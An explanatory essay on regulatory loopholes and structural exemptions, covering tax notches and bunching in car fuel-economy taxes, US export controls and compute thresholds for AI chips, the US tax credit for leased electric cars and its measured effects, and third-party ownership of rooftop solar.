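# Loopholes and exemptions in AI compute rules and AI subsidies

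## When an exemption changes behaviour

Taxes, subsidies and trade restrictions usually apply to particular kinds of deal, so two deals that leave everyone in nearly the same position can be treated differently. Many US states, for example, exempt groceries from sales tax but tax restaurant meals, so a customer may pay no tax on a pasta salad from a supermarket and full tax on the same salad from the restaurant next door. Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017), in *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation*, point out that there is little difference between the two categories when a supermarket sells prepared meals that people can eat on the spot. They also suggest that supermarkets may have added salad bars and cafés partly because of the tax difference.

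Rules on artificial intelligence have similar boundaries. The US government restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, but a company that cannot buy these chips may be able to rent their computing power from abroad. Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and some tax breaks for data centres depend on who owns the equipment. Most of the good evidence on how people respond to such boundaries comes from outside AI, and the best-measured case is a US tax credit for leased electric cars.

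### Exemptions, loopholes and avoidance

An eligibility rule determines which people, products or deals receive a benefit or fall under a restriction. A deal's transaction structure is its legal form, such as a sale, a lease, the rental of a service or a purchase through a subsidiary. A structural exemption is a gap or exception that depends on the form of a deal, the identity of a party or a measured quantity, so nearly equivalent arrangements get different treatment.

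Legal scholars call the exploitation of such gaps regulatory arbitrage. In *The Law of Two Prices*, Partnoy (2019) describes the gap as one between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. Victor Fleischer, in an abstract on TaxProf Blog (*Fleischer*, 2010), describes parties who restructure a deal to exploit that gap. In *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, Cauble (2017) cites a financial instrument that counts as debt for tax purposes and as equity under capital requirements. She concludes that such an inconsistency is not necessarily a problem in itself, which seems right because a tax authority and a financial regulator classify the same instrument for different reasons.

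"Loophole" is harder to define. Traditionally, it means an unintended provision or gap that lets someone out of an obligation, as Cole explains in *Of Loopholes and Tax Expenditures*. The tax scholar Heather Field found that people also use it for ambiguities in a statute, breaches of the law's spirit, favours to special interests, and even ordinary tax breaks that a legislature granted on purpose, according to a summary by her law school, UC Law SF. Field would drop the word. She argues that the label has no legal consequence and mostly expresses the speaker's dislike, according to a Jotwell review of her article. She would have critics state their policy objection, such as lost revenue or unfairness, and name who is responsible. Her complaint has force, but the word is still useful in a narrower sense, for a structural exemption that people use in a way that defeats the rule's stated purpose.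 People often disagree about whether a given exemption qualifies because they disagree about the rule's purpose.

Avoiding a rule means lawfully arranging one's affairs to fall outside it, while evading a rule means breaking it and hiding the fact. The United Nations (2014) noted that writers have not always used the two terms precisely. HMRC's *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019), a glossary from the UK tax authority, defines evasion as deliberately and illegally failing to declare what one owes, but limits avoidance to bending the rules for an advantage that Parliament did not intend. By that definition, a shopper who buys groceries to escape the restaurant tax is not engaged in avoidance. Untested readings of the law fall in a grey area between avoidance and evasion, and the Tax Policy Center observes that economists tend to see a clear dividing line there while lawyers see it very differently.

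Field's question about who is responsible matters in practice because some exemptions are oversights and others are deliberate. Gillitzer and his co-authors recount that when the United States taxed arrow shafts of 18 inches or more, manufacturers made arrows 17.9 inches long. It is hard to believe that the drafters meant to favour those. The US Gas Guzzler Tax, a charge on cars with high fuel consumption, has always exempted light trucks, and this was deliberate. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) reports that the original intention was to spare vehicles used for farming and commerce.

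An exemption can also appear after enactment, when an agency decides how a statute applies to a case that the drafters left open. Even a small administrative choice can create a new threshold. US regulations require whole numbers on fuel-economy labels, so a car that achieves 29.49 miles per gallon on the highway is labelled 29 and one that achieves 29.50 is labelled 30. Sallee and Slemrod found that carmakers adjusted their vehicles to gain from the rounding. An agency can usually revise its own interpretation or rounding rule, but closing a gap in a statute may require a new statute.

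### When a party switches

A party changes the form of its deal when the different treatment is worth more than the cost of changing. That cost includes legal fees, delay, and the loss from a less suitable arrangement, such as renting something the party would rather own.

Suppose a government offers a benefit of 25 for using one form of a deal, and every party would otherwise choose another form. Suppose also that the parties' switching costs are spread evenly from 0 to 40. The parties with costs below 25 switch, and they make up 25/40, or 62.5%, of the total. Their costs are spread evenly from 0 to 25, so the average switcher spends 12.5 to gain 25.

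For every 100 parties, the government pays out 62.5 × 25 = 1,562.5, which is a transfer from taxpayers to the parties that switch. Those parties use up 62.5 × 12.5 = 781.25, half of the outlay, on paperwork and second-best arrangements, and keep the other half as a net gain. Only the half they use up is waste, and any public benefit from the favoured form counts against it.

If the benefit of switching is *b* and the costs of switching are spread evenly from 0 to *C*, a share *b*/*C* of the parties switches, as long as *b* is no larger than *C*. The waste averaged over all parties is then *b*²/(2*C*), so doubling the benefit quadruples the waste. The table shows results for different numbers.

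| Invented case, per 100 parties | Share that switches | Average cost per switcher | Paid out | Used up in switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit 25, costs 0 to 40 | 62.5% | 12.5 | 1,562.5 | 781.25 |
| Benefit 12.5, costs 0 to 40 | 31.25% | 6.25 | 390.6 | 195.3 |
| Benefit 25, costs 0 to 20 | 100% | 10 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Benefit 25, costs 0 to 4 | 100% | 2 | 2,500 | 200 |

As switching gets cheaper, total waste can rise at first because more parties switch, and then fall. When switching is very cheap, a subsidy leads to little waste but a large bill for the treasury. The same arithmetic applies to a restriction, except that the treasury pays nothing and *b* is what the restricted party gains by escaping the rule. When escape costs almost nothing, little is wasted, but the restriction has almost no effect.

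Real switching costs are not evenly distributed, and an exemption's effect on behaviour depends on how many parties have costs below the benefit. Close substitutes increase that number. Gillitzer and his co-authors describe two examples of what they call tax-driven product innovation. In Indonesia, manufacturers responded to a tax preference for motorcycles with a three-wheeled model whose long benches seat up to eight. In Chile, panel trucks were fitted with glass windows and upholstered seats once the tax on cars rose well above the tax on trucks.

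Intermediaries such as leasing companies and brokers can also lower costs by paying once for a contract template and using it in thousands of deals. A change of form that would never be worth the expense for a single buyer then becomes routine. The car industry offers indirect evidence, because carmakers also spread the fixed cost of re-engineering a model over every unit they sell. Sallee and Slemrod found that models with higher sales were more likely to sit just on the favourable side of a tax threshold, by about three percentage points for each doubling of sales (assuming they used natural logarithms). A lower tax also raises sales, which could produce the same pattern, but they argue that buyers would have to be extraordinarily sensitive to price for this to explain it.

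The results are mixed on whether a larger benefit also produces more switching, as would be expected. Among taxed cars, the amount at stake made no detectable difference. A second dataset did show an effect, but it came almost entirely from the threshold where the tax begins.

Weak verification helps switchers because they can change a description and nothing else. Carmakers could in principle repeat a fuel-economy test until they got a lucky result, but US rules limit the gain by requiring them to report and average every valid test.

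### Notches and bunching

A notch is a threshold at which the whole benefit or burden applies at once, so a small change in a measured quantity has a large effect. Under the Gas Guzzler Tax schedule in force since 1991, the tax is $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 mpg and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4, a difference of $900 for a tenth of a mile per gallon.

The switching condition implies that parties just on the unfavourable side of such a threshold will move, because they have little to change, while those far beyond it will stay where they are and pay the higher charge. In the model of Gillitzer et al., buyers choose among goods with two characteristics, such as a car's carrying capacity and style, and a higher tax rate applies when one of these exceeds a threshold. Buyers who wanted less than the threshold don't change their choice. Some who wanted a little more choose exactly the threshold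 amount. Those with strong enough tastes pay the higher rate, and the marginal buyer is indifferent between these last two options. The result is bunching, an unusual concentration of cases just on the favourable side of the threshold.

Sallee and Slemrod looked for bunching in US tax records. Between 1991 and 2009, the Gas Guzzler Tax rose each time a model's fuel-economy rating dropped from a .5 decimal to a .4. Without an incentive, about as many models should have ended in .5 as in .4. Of 1,221 taxed models, 150 ended in .5 and 99 in .4. The probability of a split this uneven arising by chance is 0.0007, and accounting for the overall shape of the distribution barely changed that figure.

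The same test found no bunching where there was no incentive, either among 5,422 passenger cars too efficient to owe the tax or among 3,236 exempt light trucks. An engineering quirk is therefore an unlikely explanation for the bunching among taxed cars. The response was strongest at 22.5 mpg, where the tax starts. A smooth curve fitted to the rest of the data predicted that 57% of cars within 1 mpg of that point would be above it, but the actual figure was 82%. Crossing that line saves $1,000 and avoids the official "gas guzzler" label, and the data cannot separate the two motives.

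A Canadian policy came closer to an experiment. In March 2007 the government announced fuel-economy taxes and rebates with several notches, apparently surprising carmakers, who had already designed and rated their 2007 models. Sallee and Slemrod matched 812 of those models to their 2008 versions. Forty-six changed tax or rebate status, 41 of them for the better. General progress in fuel economy could explain some of that, but it cannot easily explain why, among models that had been close to a better bracket and whose consumption changed, 26 landed within 0.2 litres per 100 km on the better side of the threshold and 3 landed within the same distance on the worse side.

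Most of the methods were minor, such as low-friction lubricants, panels under the body or reprogrammed gear shifts. One device forces a manual gearbox from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds. Many people believe carmakers fit it to reduce the tax, and other firms sell kits that claim to disable it. If carmakers do fit it for that reason and the kits work, the money is wasted, because the carmaker spends it to pass a test and the owner spends more to undo the result.

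Sallee and Slemrod estimate that these last-minute adjustments lower welfare overall, assuming carmakers had already made every improvement that was worthwhile for their customers. But they also cite Blinder and Rosen (1985), whose simulations showed that a single threshold can beat a smooth subsidy in some conditions because less money goes to people who would have bought the product anyway. Gillitzer and his co-authors argue that some notches belong even in a well-designed system, because governments cannot set a separate rate for every conceivable product and must draw lines somewhere. Bunching is therefore good evidence that people respond to a line, but it does not show whether the line was a mistake.

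### AI chips, computing power and export licences

AI chips are processors that perform very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and developers use them to train and run AI models. A developer can buy the chips or use cloud rental, in which a provider keeps the chips in its own data centre and sells time on them. Cloud rental gives the customer remote access, which means using a chip's computing power over a network without taking delivery of the chip.

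The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An export licence is its permission to send a controlled item to a particular destination or recipient. The main entry for advanced chips on its control list is 3A090. In October 2023, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) rewrote that entry and replaced a catch-all for other listed items of equal performance with named paragraphs in nine entries. A correction in the Federal Register (2025) confirmed that, as of that February, the chips in the first paragraph of 3A090 required a licence worldwide.

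BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A hypothetical chip that performs 500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 8,000, and so does one that performs 1,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. BIS's definitions page also lists an older measure, adjusted peak performance, which counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI work mostly uses shorter numbers, so a chip could be excellent for AI and score poorly on the older measure. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, licence applicants must now state the total TPP of each item and submit a purchase order, which generally caps the quantity that BIS will license.

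Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), that a developer uses to train a model, whereas TPP measures a chip's speed. A thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁷ seconds, about 116 days, perform 10²⁵ operations, and a hundred such chips reach the same total in about three years. A limit on chip performance therefore slows a developer down without capping the total, while a threshold on training compute applies regardless of how fast the hardware is.

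### What an exemption turns on

An exemption can depend on the form of a deal, the identity of a party, a measured quantity or a declared use. Many rules combine several of these conditions, but each differs in how hard it is to switch into the exempt category and in what has to be proved.

When an exemption depends on the form of a deal, such as whether food is sold as groceries or as a restaurant meal, or whether chips are bought or rented, the parties may need only a new contract to move from one category to the other. The documents are usually genuine and easy to inspect, but inspecting them does not help, because parties who say they are renting chips really have signed a lease.

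If a test of identity covers only the immediate buyer, a company can pass it cheaply by setting up a subsidiary in another country. BIS often checks the buyer's parent company too. A rule on one of its licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without an individual licence, covers entities that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5 (Federal Register, 2024). Group D:5 is the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Moving the parent of a corporate group costs far more than registering a subsidiary, but an official then has to find out who the ultimate parent is.

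Thresholds on measured quantities, such as fuel economy, arrow length, total processing performance (TPP) and training compute, create notches, where a small change in the quantity changes how the rule applies. Responses to these thresholds are the easiest to see in data, because anyone with the measurements can check for bunching near the threshold. Crossing the threshold usually requires changing the product itself, which costs more than a new contract, but the change may be as small as a tenth of a mile per gallon.

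Declared use is the easiest thing to change on paper, because the description can change while the goods stay the same. A firm can relabel ordinary spending as research, for example. The benefit also often comes before the use. Drafters therefore like to base the exemption on something an official can see instead. Gillitzer and his co-authors repeat an account that Swedish tax law let the pop group Abba deduct the cost of stage outfits only if nobody could wear them in the street, and that the band chose its outfits to qualify.

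The Gas Guzzler Tax exempts light trucks, using vehicle type as a proxy for farm and commercial use. In 1985, when the tax began to apply to cars rated as high as 20 mpg, the market share of cars rated between 20 and 22.5 mpg fell steeply and that of light trucks in the same range jumped. Sallee reads this as evidence that manufacturers designed vehicles to qualify as trucks. The timing fits, but truck status also made it easier to meet separate fleet-wide fuel-economy standards, so the tax may explain only part of the shift.

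## The US tax credit for leased electric cars

The Inflation Reduction Act, a US climate and industrial law passed in August 2022, offered a federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for a new electric car. Buyers got the credit only if their income was below a limit and the car met price and origin requirements. None of these conditions applied if a company bought the same car and leased it to the same person. Leasing rose steeply after the credit for leased cars took effect in January 2023. Researchers could measure the response closely because US registration records separate leases from purchases.

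### Two credits for the same car

Congress created the buyers' credit, section 30D of the US tax code, in 2008. According to Allcott, Kane and colleagues (2026) in *The Effects of “Buy American”*, the credit used to phase out for each manufacturer that had sold 200,000 electric cars. Tesla and General Motors had already lost it, so by mid-2023 the old credit would have gone mostly to foreign brands. The new law removed the sales limit and added tests that favoured cars made in North America. It also created section 45W, a credit for commercial vehicles.

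| | Section 30D (buyers) | Section 45W (businesses) |
|---|---|---|
| Final assembly | North America, from 17 August 2022 | No test |
| Battery minerals | From 18 April 2023, 40% from the US or a free-trade partner, or recycled in North America, for half the credit | No test |
| Battery components | From 18 April 2023, 50% from North America, for the other half | No test |
| Income limit | $150,000 single, $225,000 head of household, $300,000 married couple, from January 2023 | None |
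| List price limit | $55,000 for cars, $80,000 for SUVs, vans and pickups, from January 2023 | None |
| Maximum for a light vehicle | $7,500 | $7,500 |

The battery tests were due to tighten every year until 2029. All battery components would have had to come from North America by then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Tax Credit Exception for Leased Electric Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. From 2024, a car also lost the whole credit if any battery component came from a "foreign entity of concern", a company under significant influence from the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The ban was extended to critical minerals in 2025, but Section 45W had no such ban.

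The commercial credit had its own formula. It paid the lowest of $7,500, 30% of the vehicle's cost (15% for a plug-in hybrid), and the vehicle's extra cost over a comparable petrol model. The 30% limit reaches $7,500 for a $25,000 vehicle, so most battery-electric cars could qualify for the full amount if they cost at least $7,500 more than comparable petrol models.

### Treasury and the words "or lease"

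Section 45W applied to a vehicle "acquired for use or lease by the taxpayer and not for resale". That covers a van that a plumber buys for work and, on a literal reading, a car that a finance company buys and leases to a family.

Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who shaped the law and cast a pivotal vote for it, objected to that reading before the credit took effect. On 12 December 2022 he asked the Treasury to exclude vehicles for lease, rental or ride-sharing. He argued that manufacturers would otherwise use the commercial credit to escape the sourcing rules on the credit for buyers, according to the law firm Katten in *Treasury Releases Guidance on Electric Vehicle Tax Credits*. The Treasury declined, and on 29 December its tax agency, the IRS (2022), published questions and answers on the credits. According to one answer, which Electrek reproduced, a leasing business's right to the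 credit depends on who owns the vehicle for federal tax purposes. In a genuine lease, the leasing company is the owner.

Manchin attacked the guidance the same day (CPA Practice Advisor, 2022). The Treasury defended it by saying that Congress had made the choice. "There was no room for Treasury interpretation," a spokeswoman told Tom Krisher of the Associated Press (*The easiest way to get a $7,500 tax credit on an electric car*, 2023).

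The wording favours the Treasury, since it includes leases and does not restrict how the customer may use the car. But "no room" is too strong, because the statute also authorised the Treasury to write rules to carry out the statute's purposes. The IRS used its powers in *Section 45W Credit for Qualified Commercial Clean Vehicles* (2025), a proposed regulation that would have added several conditions the statute does not spell out, including that the taxpayer use the vehicle entirely for business. Leasing companies would still have met this condition, because leasing cars is their business, even if their customers used the cars only for personal trips.

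### How much reached the driver

The leasing company claimed the credit on its own tax return and did not have to share it with the driver. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, a dealer cuts the down payment by $1,000 and keeps the other $6,500. An analyst at the market research firm J.D. Power told Krisher that some companies passed on the whole credit and others only part of it. Hyundai advertised a "$7,500 EV Lease Bonus" on a version of its Ioniq 5 made outside North America.

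J.D. Power also found that the average monthly cost of a three-year electric-car lease fell by $403 between December 2022 and the following spring, and attributed this largely to the credit. But $7,500 spread over 36 months is about $208 a month, so the credit can explain roughly half of the fall. Electric cars were also getting cheaper, after Tesla cut its prices at the end of 2022 and other carmakers followed.

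Allcott and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing the lease price and the purchase price of the same car in the same month, which removes any trend that the two share. A lease payment buys only a few years of driving, so they first converted each lease into a price for the whole car:

*lease price* = *d* + Σ *δ*ˢ⁻¹*m* + (1 − *D*)*p*

Here *d* is the down payment, *m* the monthly payment, *δ* a monthly discount factor and *p* the average purchase price. The sum runs over the months *s* of the lease. *D* is the share of its value that the car loses by the end of the lease, so the last term is the resale value, which a buyer would still own but a lessee hands back. In an invented example, a driver leases a $50,000 car for three years with $3,000 down and $450 a month. The monthly payments total $16,200 before discounting. If the car loses 20% of its value in the first year and 15%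 in each later year, as the researchers assume, it is worth $28,900 at the end. The lease price is then about $48,100, or $1,900 less than the purchase price.

For models assembled outside North America, the lease price fell by $5,677 (95% confidence interval $4,055 to $7,299) relative to the purchase price between late 2022 and the summer of 2023. Drivers therefore received about three-quarters of the credit on average. The true share may be higher, because the researchers suspect their data miss some rebates that manufacturers paid directly.

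In a survey of more than 250 dealerships, several proposed that the customer lease a car and buy it out soon afterwards, so that what was effectively a purchase would earn the commercial credit. Trade journalists called this a "loophole within a loophole". Allcott and his co-authors tracked individual cars through Texas registration records and found that the practice existed but was quite rare. The IRS proposal of 2025 would have taken the credit back from a company that sold the car within 18 months, and would have denied it where the lease was really a sale. Neither rule would have affected much of the shift to leasing, since most customers had signed ordinary leases.

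### The shift to leasing

To measure that shift, Allcott and colleagues assembled monthly US registrations of new vehicles for personal use from January 2022 to December 2023. They added the terms of 6.8 million dealership transactions, about 31% of the national total, and purchase prices from California's registration records. The dealership data leave out Tesla, which sells directly to customers, so the researchers collected its lease terms from the web. They analyzed the data by "submodel", a model with a particular trim and engine type.

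The method is an event study, which tracks a group before and after a rule changes and compares it with a group that the change does not target. In simplified form, the lease share *y* of submodel *k* in month *t* is

*y*ₖₜ = *φ*ₖ + *ν*ₜ + *γ*ₛ + *ε*ₖₜ

where *φ*ₖ is the submodel's usual level, *ν*ₜ is whatever affected all vehicles that month and *ε*ₖₜ is noise. The term of interest is *γ*ₛ, the extra lease share of the electric cars in a group *s* months from January 2023. Petrol cars serve as the comparison. They are an imperfect one, because a driver who gives up a leased petrol car for a leased electric one changes both groups, so the estimates are relative rather than absolute.

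The two credits created very different incentives to lease for different electric cars. Models assembled outside North America, such as the Hyundai Ioniq 5 and BMW i4, lost the purchase credit in August 2022 and could earn the lease credit from January 2023. Their lease share rose by 40 to 45 percentage points relative to the petrol trend over 2023, which the paper's introduction rounds to roughly 50. The main Tesla and General Motors models regained the purchase credit and gained the lease credit, both in January 2023. Their lease share barely changed until Tesla introduced lease rebates at the end of the year. The lease share of all other electric cars, some of which lost half or all of the purchase credit in April 2023, rose by 20 to 30 points.

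This pattern follows from the switching condition in Section 1, since most Tesla buyers could collect $7,500 without switching to a lease. A general move towards leasing, caused by higher interest rates, for example, would not easily explain why leasing did not also rise at Tesla.

Leases made up 5% of Hyundai's US electric-car deliveries in 2022 and 30% in the first quarter of 2023, according to Krisher, and the Congressional Research Service puts the share above 40% by December 2023. NBER's *The Inflation Reduction Act and the Electric Vehicle Market* (2025), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reports that the share of electric cars on lease across all brands doubled from 15% to 30% between December 2022 and December 2023. By the third quarter of 2024, more people were leasing new electric cars than buying them with a loan, the credit agency TransUnion told Green Car Reports.

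### Many leases, few extra cars

A higher lease share could mean that the exemption brought new drivers to electric cars, or that people who wanted one anyway leased instead of buying. To separate the two effects, Allcott and colleagues modeled the car market in July and August 2023 and simulated it under other rules.

In the model, each household chooses among every submodel, to buy or to lease, or chooses no new vehicle. The value of an option to a household is

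*U* = *ξ* − *α*(*p* − *τ*) + *βX* + *ε*

where *ξ* is the option's general appeal, *p* its price and *τ* any purchase credit for which the household qualifies. The weight on money, *α*, depends on income, and so do the tastes for electric cars and for leasing in *βX*. The last term, *ε*, is personal taste, and it is similar for similar options. Someone who no longer wants to buy a particular electric saloon is therefore most likely to lease the same car. Another electric saloon comes next, then an electric car of another type, and finally a petrol car. Seventeen carmakers set prices to maximise profit given their rivals' prices, and a lease credit works like a cut in the cost of supplying a leased car.

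The researchers chose the model's parameters to reproduce eight facts. One, from the event study, is a 39-point rise in lease share for a $5,677 fall in the relative lease price, averaged over July and August. Another, from a buyer survey, is that 53% of electric-car owners who named a second choice named another electric car. The researchers took the response to price from earlier research, which estimated that a 1% rise in a car model's price cuts its sales by 5.36%.

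They then closed the exemption by applying the assembly and battery tests to leases as well as purchases.

| Annual rate, 2023 market | With the exemption | With origin tests on leases |
|---|---|---|
| Electric-car registrations | 1,184,000 | 1,134,000 |
| of which US firms | 835,000 | 834,000 |
| of which foreign firms | 349,000 | 300,000 |
| Share of electric cars on lease | 29.3% | 12.9% |

Multiplying the lease shares by the registrations gives about 347,000 leases a year with the exemption and 146,000 without it. The exemption produced about 200,000 extra leases but only 50,000 extra electric cars. On net, about three in four of the extra leases replaced the purchase of another electric car. Allcott and his co-authors explain that many people who leased a foreign model would otherwise have bought an American one, or the foreign one without a subsidy. Yet American firms' total sales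 hardly change. The exemption probably also helped some American models that failed part of the battery test, such as the Ford Mustang Mach-E, and this offset the sales that other American models lost.

The model also helps explain why people switched to leasing. Applying origin tests to leases lowers the lease share by 16.4 percentage points. Removing the income limit on purchases instead lowers it by 2.8 points, because high earners no longer need a lease to get the credit. Abolishing all the credits lowers it by 19.5 points. The researchers therefore attribute about 85% of the shift to the trade restrictions and 15% to the income limits. The two effects add up to 19.2 points, close to the total, so the split does not depend much on which change comes first.

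### What the public money bought

Economists often compare policies by their marginal value of public funds (MVPF), the benefit per dollar of net government cost. Here, the MVPF is the gain to consumers and carmakers, plus any reduction in harm to others from sources such as emissions and accidents, divided by the extra spending on credits. Removing the exemption would have saved $1.61 billion a year. The table reverses the calculation to show what that spending achieved from three points of view. A US planner counts profits only for US firms, and may count the damage from carbon dioxide either in the United States alone or worldwide.

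| Effect of having the exemption, $ billion a year | US profits, US carbon damage | US profits, global carbon damage | Global profits and carbon damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | +1.08 | +1.08 | +1.08 |
| Carmakers | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Reduced harm to others | 0.00 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| Total benefit | 0.73 | 0.84 | 1.09 |
| Government cost | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| MVPF | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

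The exemption returned less than it cost on every measure. Replacing the pre-2022 credits with the new ones had a marginal value of public funds (MVPF) of 1.96 to 2.22 for the United States and 1.28 globally. The US range is somewhat favourable to the new credits because it excludes foreign profits, and the old credits would mostly have subsidised foreign brands. Compared with having no electric-car credits, the new ones had an MVPF of 1.11 to 1.28 for the United States and 1.15 globally.

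The low number of extra cars is only part of the explanation, because the whole programme had the same weakness. Most recipients would have chosen an electric car anyway, so each electric car the credits added cost the government $26,500. Each one added by the exemption cost somewhat more, at $31,900. The difference in profits was larger. The credits as a whole raised US carmakers' profits by $2.56 billion a year, while the exemption lowered them by $0.35 billion. If the origin tests had covered leases, the programme would have returned about $1.52 per dollar to the United States instead of $1.28, counting global carbon damage.

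Consumers gained only 67 cents for each dollar that the exemption cost. The rest did not go to carmakers as a group, because US firms lost more than foreign firms gained. Some of it disappeared because people leased cars they would rather have owned.

### How far to trust the estimates

The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and its estimates have changed between versions. The NBER summary gave US benefits of $1.87 per dollar relative to the old credits, while the March 2026 version gives $1.96. The estimate of the best uniform subsidy rose from $6,355 to $9,606. The result for the exemption is still unfavorable after the revisions, but the second decimal place in the benefit estimates means little.

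The exemption's US score depends little on the assumed damage from carbon, because the exemption avoided only half a million tons a year. Allcott and colleagues value the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $241 worldwide and $28 within the United States. Switching from one value to the other moves the score from 0.45 to 0.52. From the global point of view, a ton would have to do about $1,270 of damage for the exemption to break even. Allcott and colleagues also assume that raising a dollar in tax costs society a dollar. If it costs $1.40, as some economists estimate, even the credits as a whole lower welfare compared with having none.

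The model predicts that the lease credit cuts lease prices by $8,022 relative to purchase prices, which is above the top of the interval measured in the data. The model may therefore overstate how much leasing the exemption caused, although unrecorded rebates could explain some of the gap. No official count is available to check the model against. When Green Car Reports asked in late 2024, the Treasury did not yet have overall figures on how much companies had claimed under section 45W for 2023.

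The study's most serious limitation is that its data end in December 2023 and its model holds factories, battery suppliers and the list of available models fixed. The purchase credit became harder to get in 2024 and 2025 because of higher battery-content requirements and the bans on Chinese content, so the exemption probably mattered to more drivers than it had in 2023. Over a longer period, the exemption could also have changed where carmakers invest, which the study does not estimate.

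### A flaw or a useful valve?

Defenders of the exemption can point out that the law's two aims, cutting emissions and building a North American battery industry, conflicted in the early years. Carmakers need years to build a plant or change battery suppliers, and by Krisher's count only 10 of the 49 electric models on sale in 2023 were eligible for the full purchase credit. Hyundai had announced a factory in Georgia before the law passed, but its imported cars still lost the credit. President Macron of France called the law "super aggressive" towards European firms. The lease credit let carmakers from allied countries keep selling while they built their plants, without Congress having to amend the law.

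The lease credit also helped some people whom the purchase credit served badly. The purchase credit could only reduce the tax a buyer owed, so someone who owed $3,000 in income tax could get at most $3,000, and in 2023 had to wait for it until filing a return. A leasing company could usually use the full $7,500, carrying forward any part it could not use at once, and could lower the driver's payments from the first month. Allcott and colleagues assume that eligible buyers collect the whole purchase credit, so their figures leave out this advantage.

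These are good arguments, but the results weaken the first. If the aim was faster adoption, dropping the origin tests for purchases would have done much more. In the model, that change adds 129,000 electric cars a year at $13,500 each, well under half of what each extra car cost through the exemption. Its MVPF is 1.63 globally and 0.85 to 1.11 for the United States. A defender could reply that Manchin would never have voted for it, which is probably true. In that case, the choice was between the exemption and no exemption, and that comparison gives an MVPF of 0.45 to 0.68.

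The exemption was an expensive and poorly targeted way to help allies. Foreign carmakers gained about $0.25 billion a year from $1.61 billion of public money. Section 45W also gave a car with a Chinese battery the same credit as one with a Korean battery. The Peterson Institute for International Economics, in a 2023 working paper quoted by Green Car Reports, argued that widespread leasing would reduce the incentive to create a battery supply chain outside China. However, the study's figures don't include the value of avoiding a trade dispute. If the exemption kept Europe or South Korea from retaliating, it was worth more than these figures suggest, but there is no estimate of how likely that was.

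The claim about wider access is true for some drivers on modest incomes, but high earners also benefited. With the exemption in place, 44% of households that had incomes above $300,000 and chose an electric car received a credit. In the model, that share would be 23% if the origin tests applied to leases.

Critics overstated the damage to American industry, at least in the short run. Closing the exemption would have added about 750 jobs to an industry of roughly 850,000. The exemption was a loophole in the narrow sense, because its use defeated the purpose of the origin tests. But most of the loss fell on taxpayers, who paid for many people to lease electric cars instead of buying them, with little change in the number of electric cars on the road.

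The exemption lasted until the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 ended both credits for vehicles acquired after 30 September of that year. The original law had authorised the credits until the end of 2032. Electric-car sales in October 2025 were 30% lower than a year earlier, partly because many people had hurried to get a car before the deadline.

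## Tax breaks that depend on who owns the equipment

The 2025 law that ended both electric-car credits left a similar gap open for rooftop solar. A household that buys solar panels no longer gets a federal tax credit, but a company that owns panels on the same roof and charges the household for them can still claim one for a time. Solar leasing has gained ground, though seemingly more slowly than car leasing did, and the evidence is weaker. The evidence from industrial equipment in the 1980s is much stronger. Similar incentives exist for data centres and AI servers, but hardly anyone has measured the response.

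### Rooftop solar after the homeowner's credit

Section 25D of the tax code gave homeowners a credit for installing solar panels. Congress had scheduled it to run until 2034, but the One Big Beautiful Bill Act ended it for spending after 31 December 2025, according to Grant Thornton's *Energy incentives under OBBBA*. Section 48E, an investment credit for businesses, lasts longer. A solar project that starts construction after 4 July 2026 must be in service by the end of 2027 to qualify, according to *Navigating the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm K&L Gates. Projects that start earlier have more time.

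With third-party ownership, a company owns the panels and claims the business credit. The household pays the company either a fixed rent or, under a power purchase agreement, a price for each unit of electricity. Utility Dive reported that the company can pass the saving from the credit on to the household.

Congress almost certainly knew about this route, because the same Act denied the business credit to companies that lease out solar water heaters or small wind turbines, for tax years beginning after 4 July 2025, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *“One Big Beautiful Bill Act” Brings Big Changes* (2025). It left the credit for leased solar panels in place. One seller's guide, *Trump’s One Big Beautiful Bill is Now Law*, advertises a "loophole", while the trade association's handbook, SEIA's *Guide for Residential Solar Installers* (2026), presents leasing as a way for customers to keep benefiting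 from tax credits. The "loophole" label fits if Congress meant to stop subsidising home solar at the end of 2025, but not if it meant to give leasing companies a longer phase-out, which is plausible given how it treated water heaters.

Third-party ownership already accounted for just over half of home installations in the first three quarters of 2025, before the change, according to figures from the research firm Wood Mackenzie in OPB's *Tax credits for solar panels are available* (2026). By comparison, about 15% of new electric cars were leased just before the car exemption took effect. The last quarter of 2025 was unusual because installers hurried to finish customer-owned systems before the deadline. Freedom Forever, which concentrates on third-party ownership, had 6.1% of the market over the year but only 3.9% in that quarter, according to Wood Mackenzie's *US distributed solar installers,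 developers and equipment suppliers navigate unprecedented change*. Comparing late 2025 with 2026 would therefore exaggerate the shift to leasing.

The figures for 2026 are mostly opinions and forecasts. In a survey covered in PV Tech's *Third-party ownership and strong market fundamentals drive ‘new shape of solar’*, 55% of installers said third-party ownership was their most popular form of finance, and almost two-thirds expected it to make up more than half of their 2026 sales. The research firm Ohm Analytics projected a share of 60% to 65% by the end of the year, according to pv magazine USA's *Prepaid leases emerge as residential solar customer pathway* (2026).

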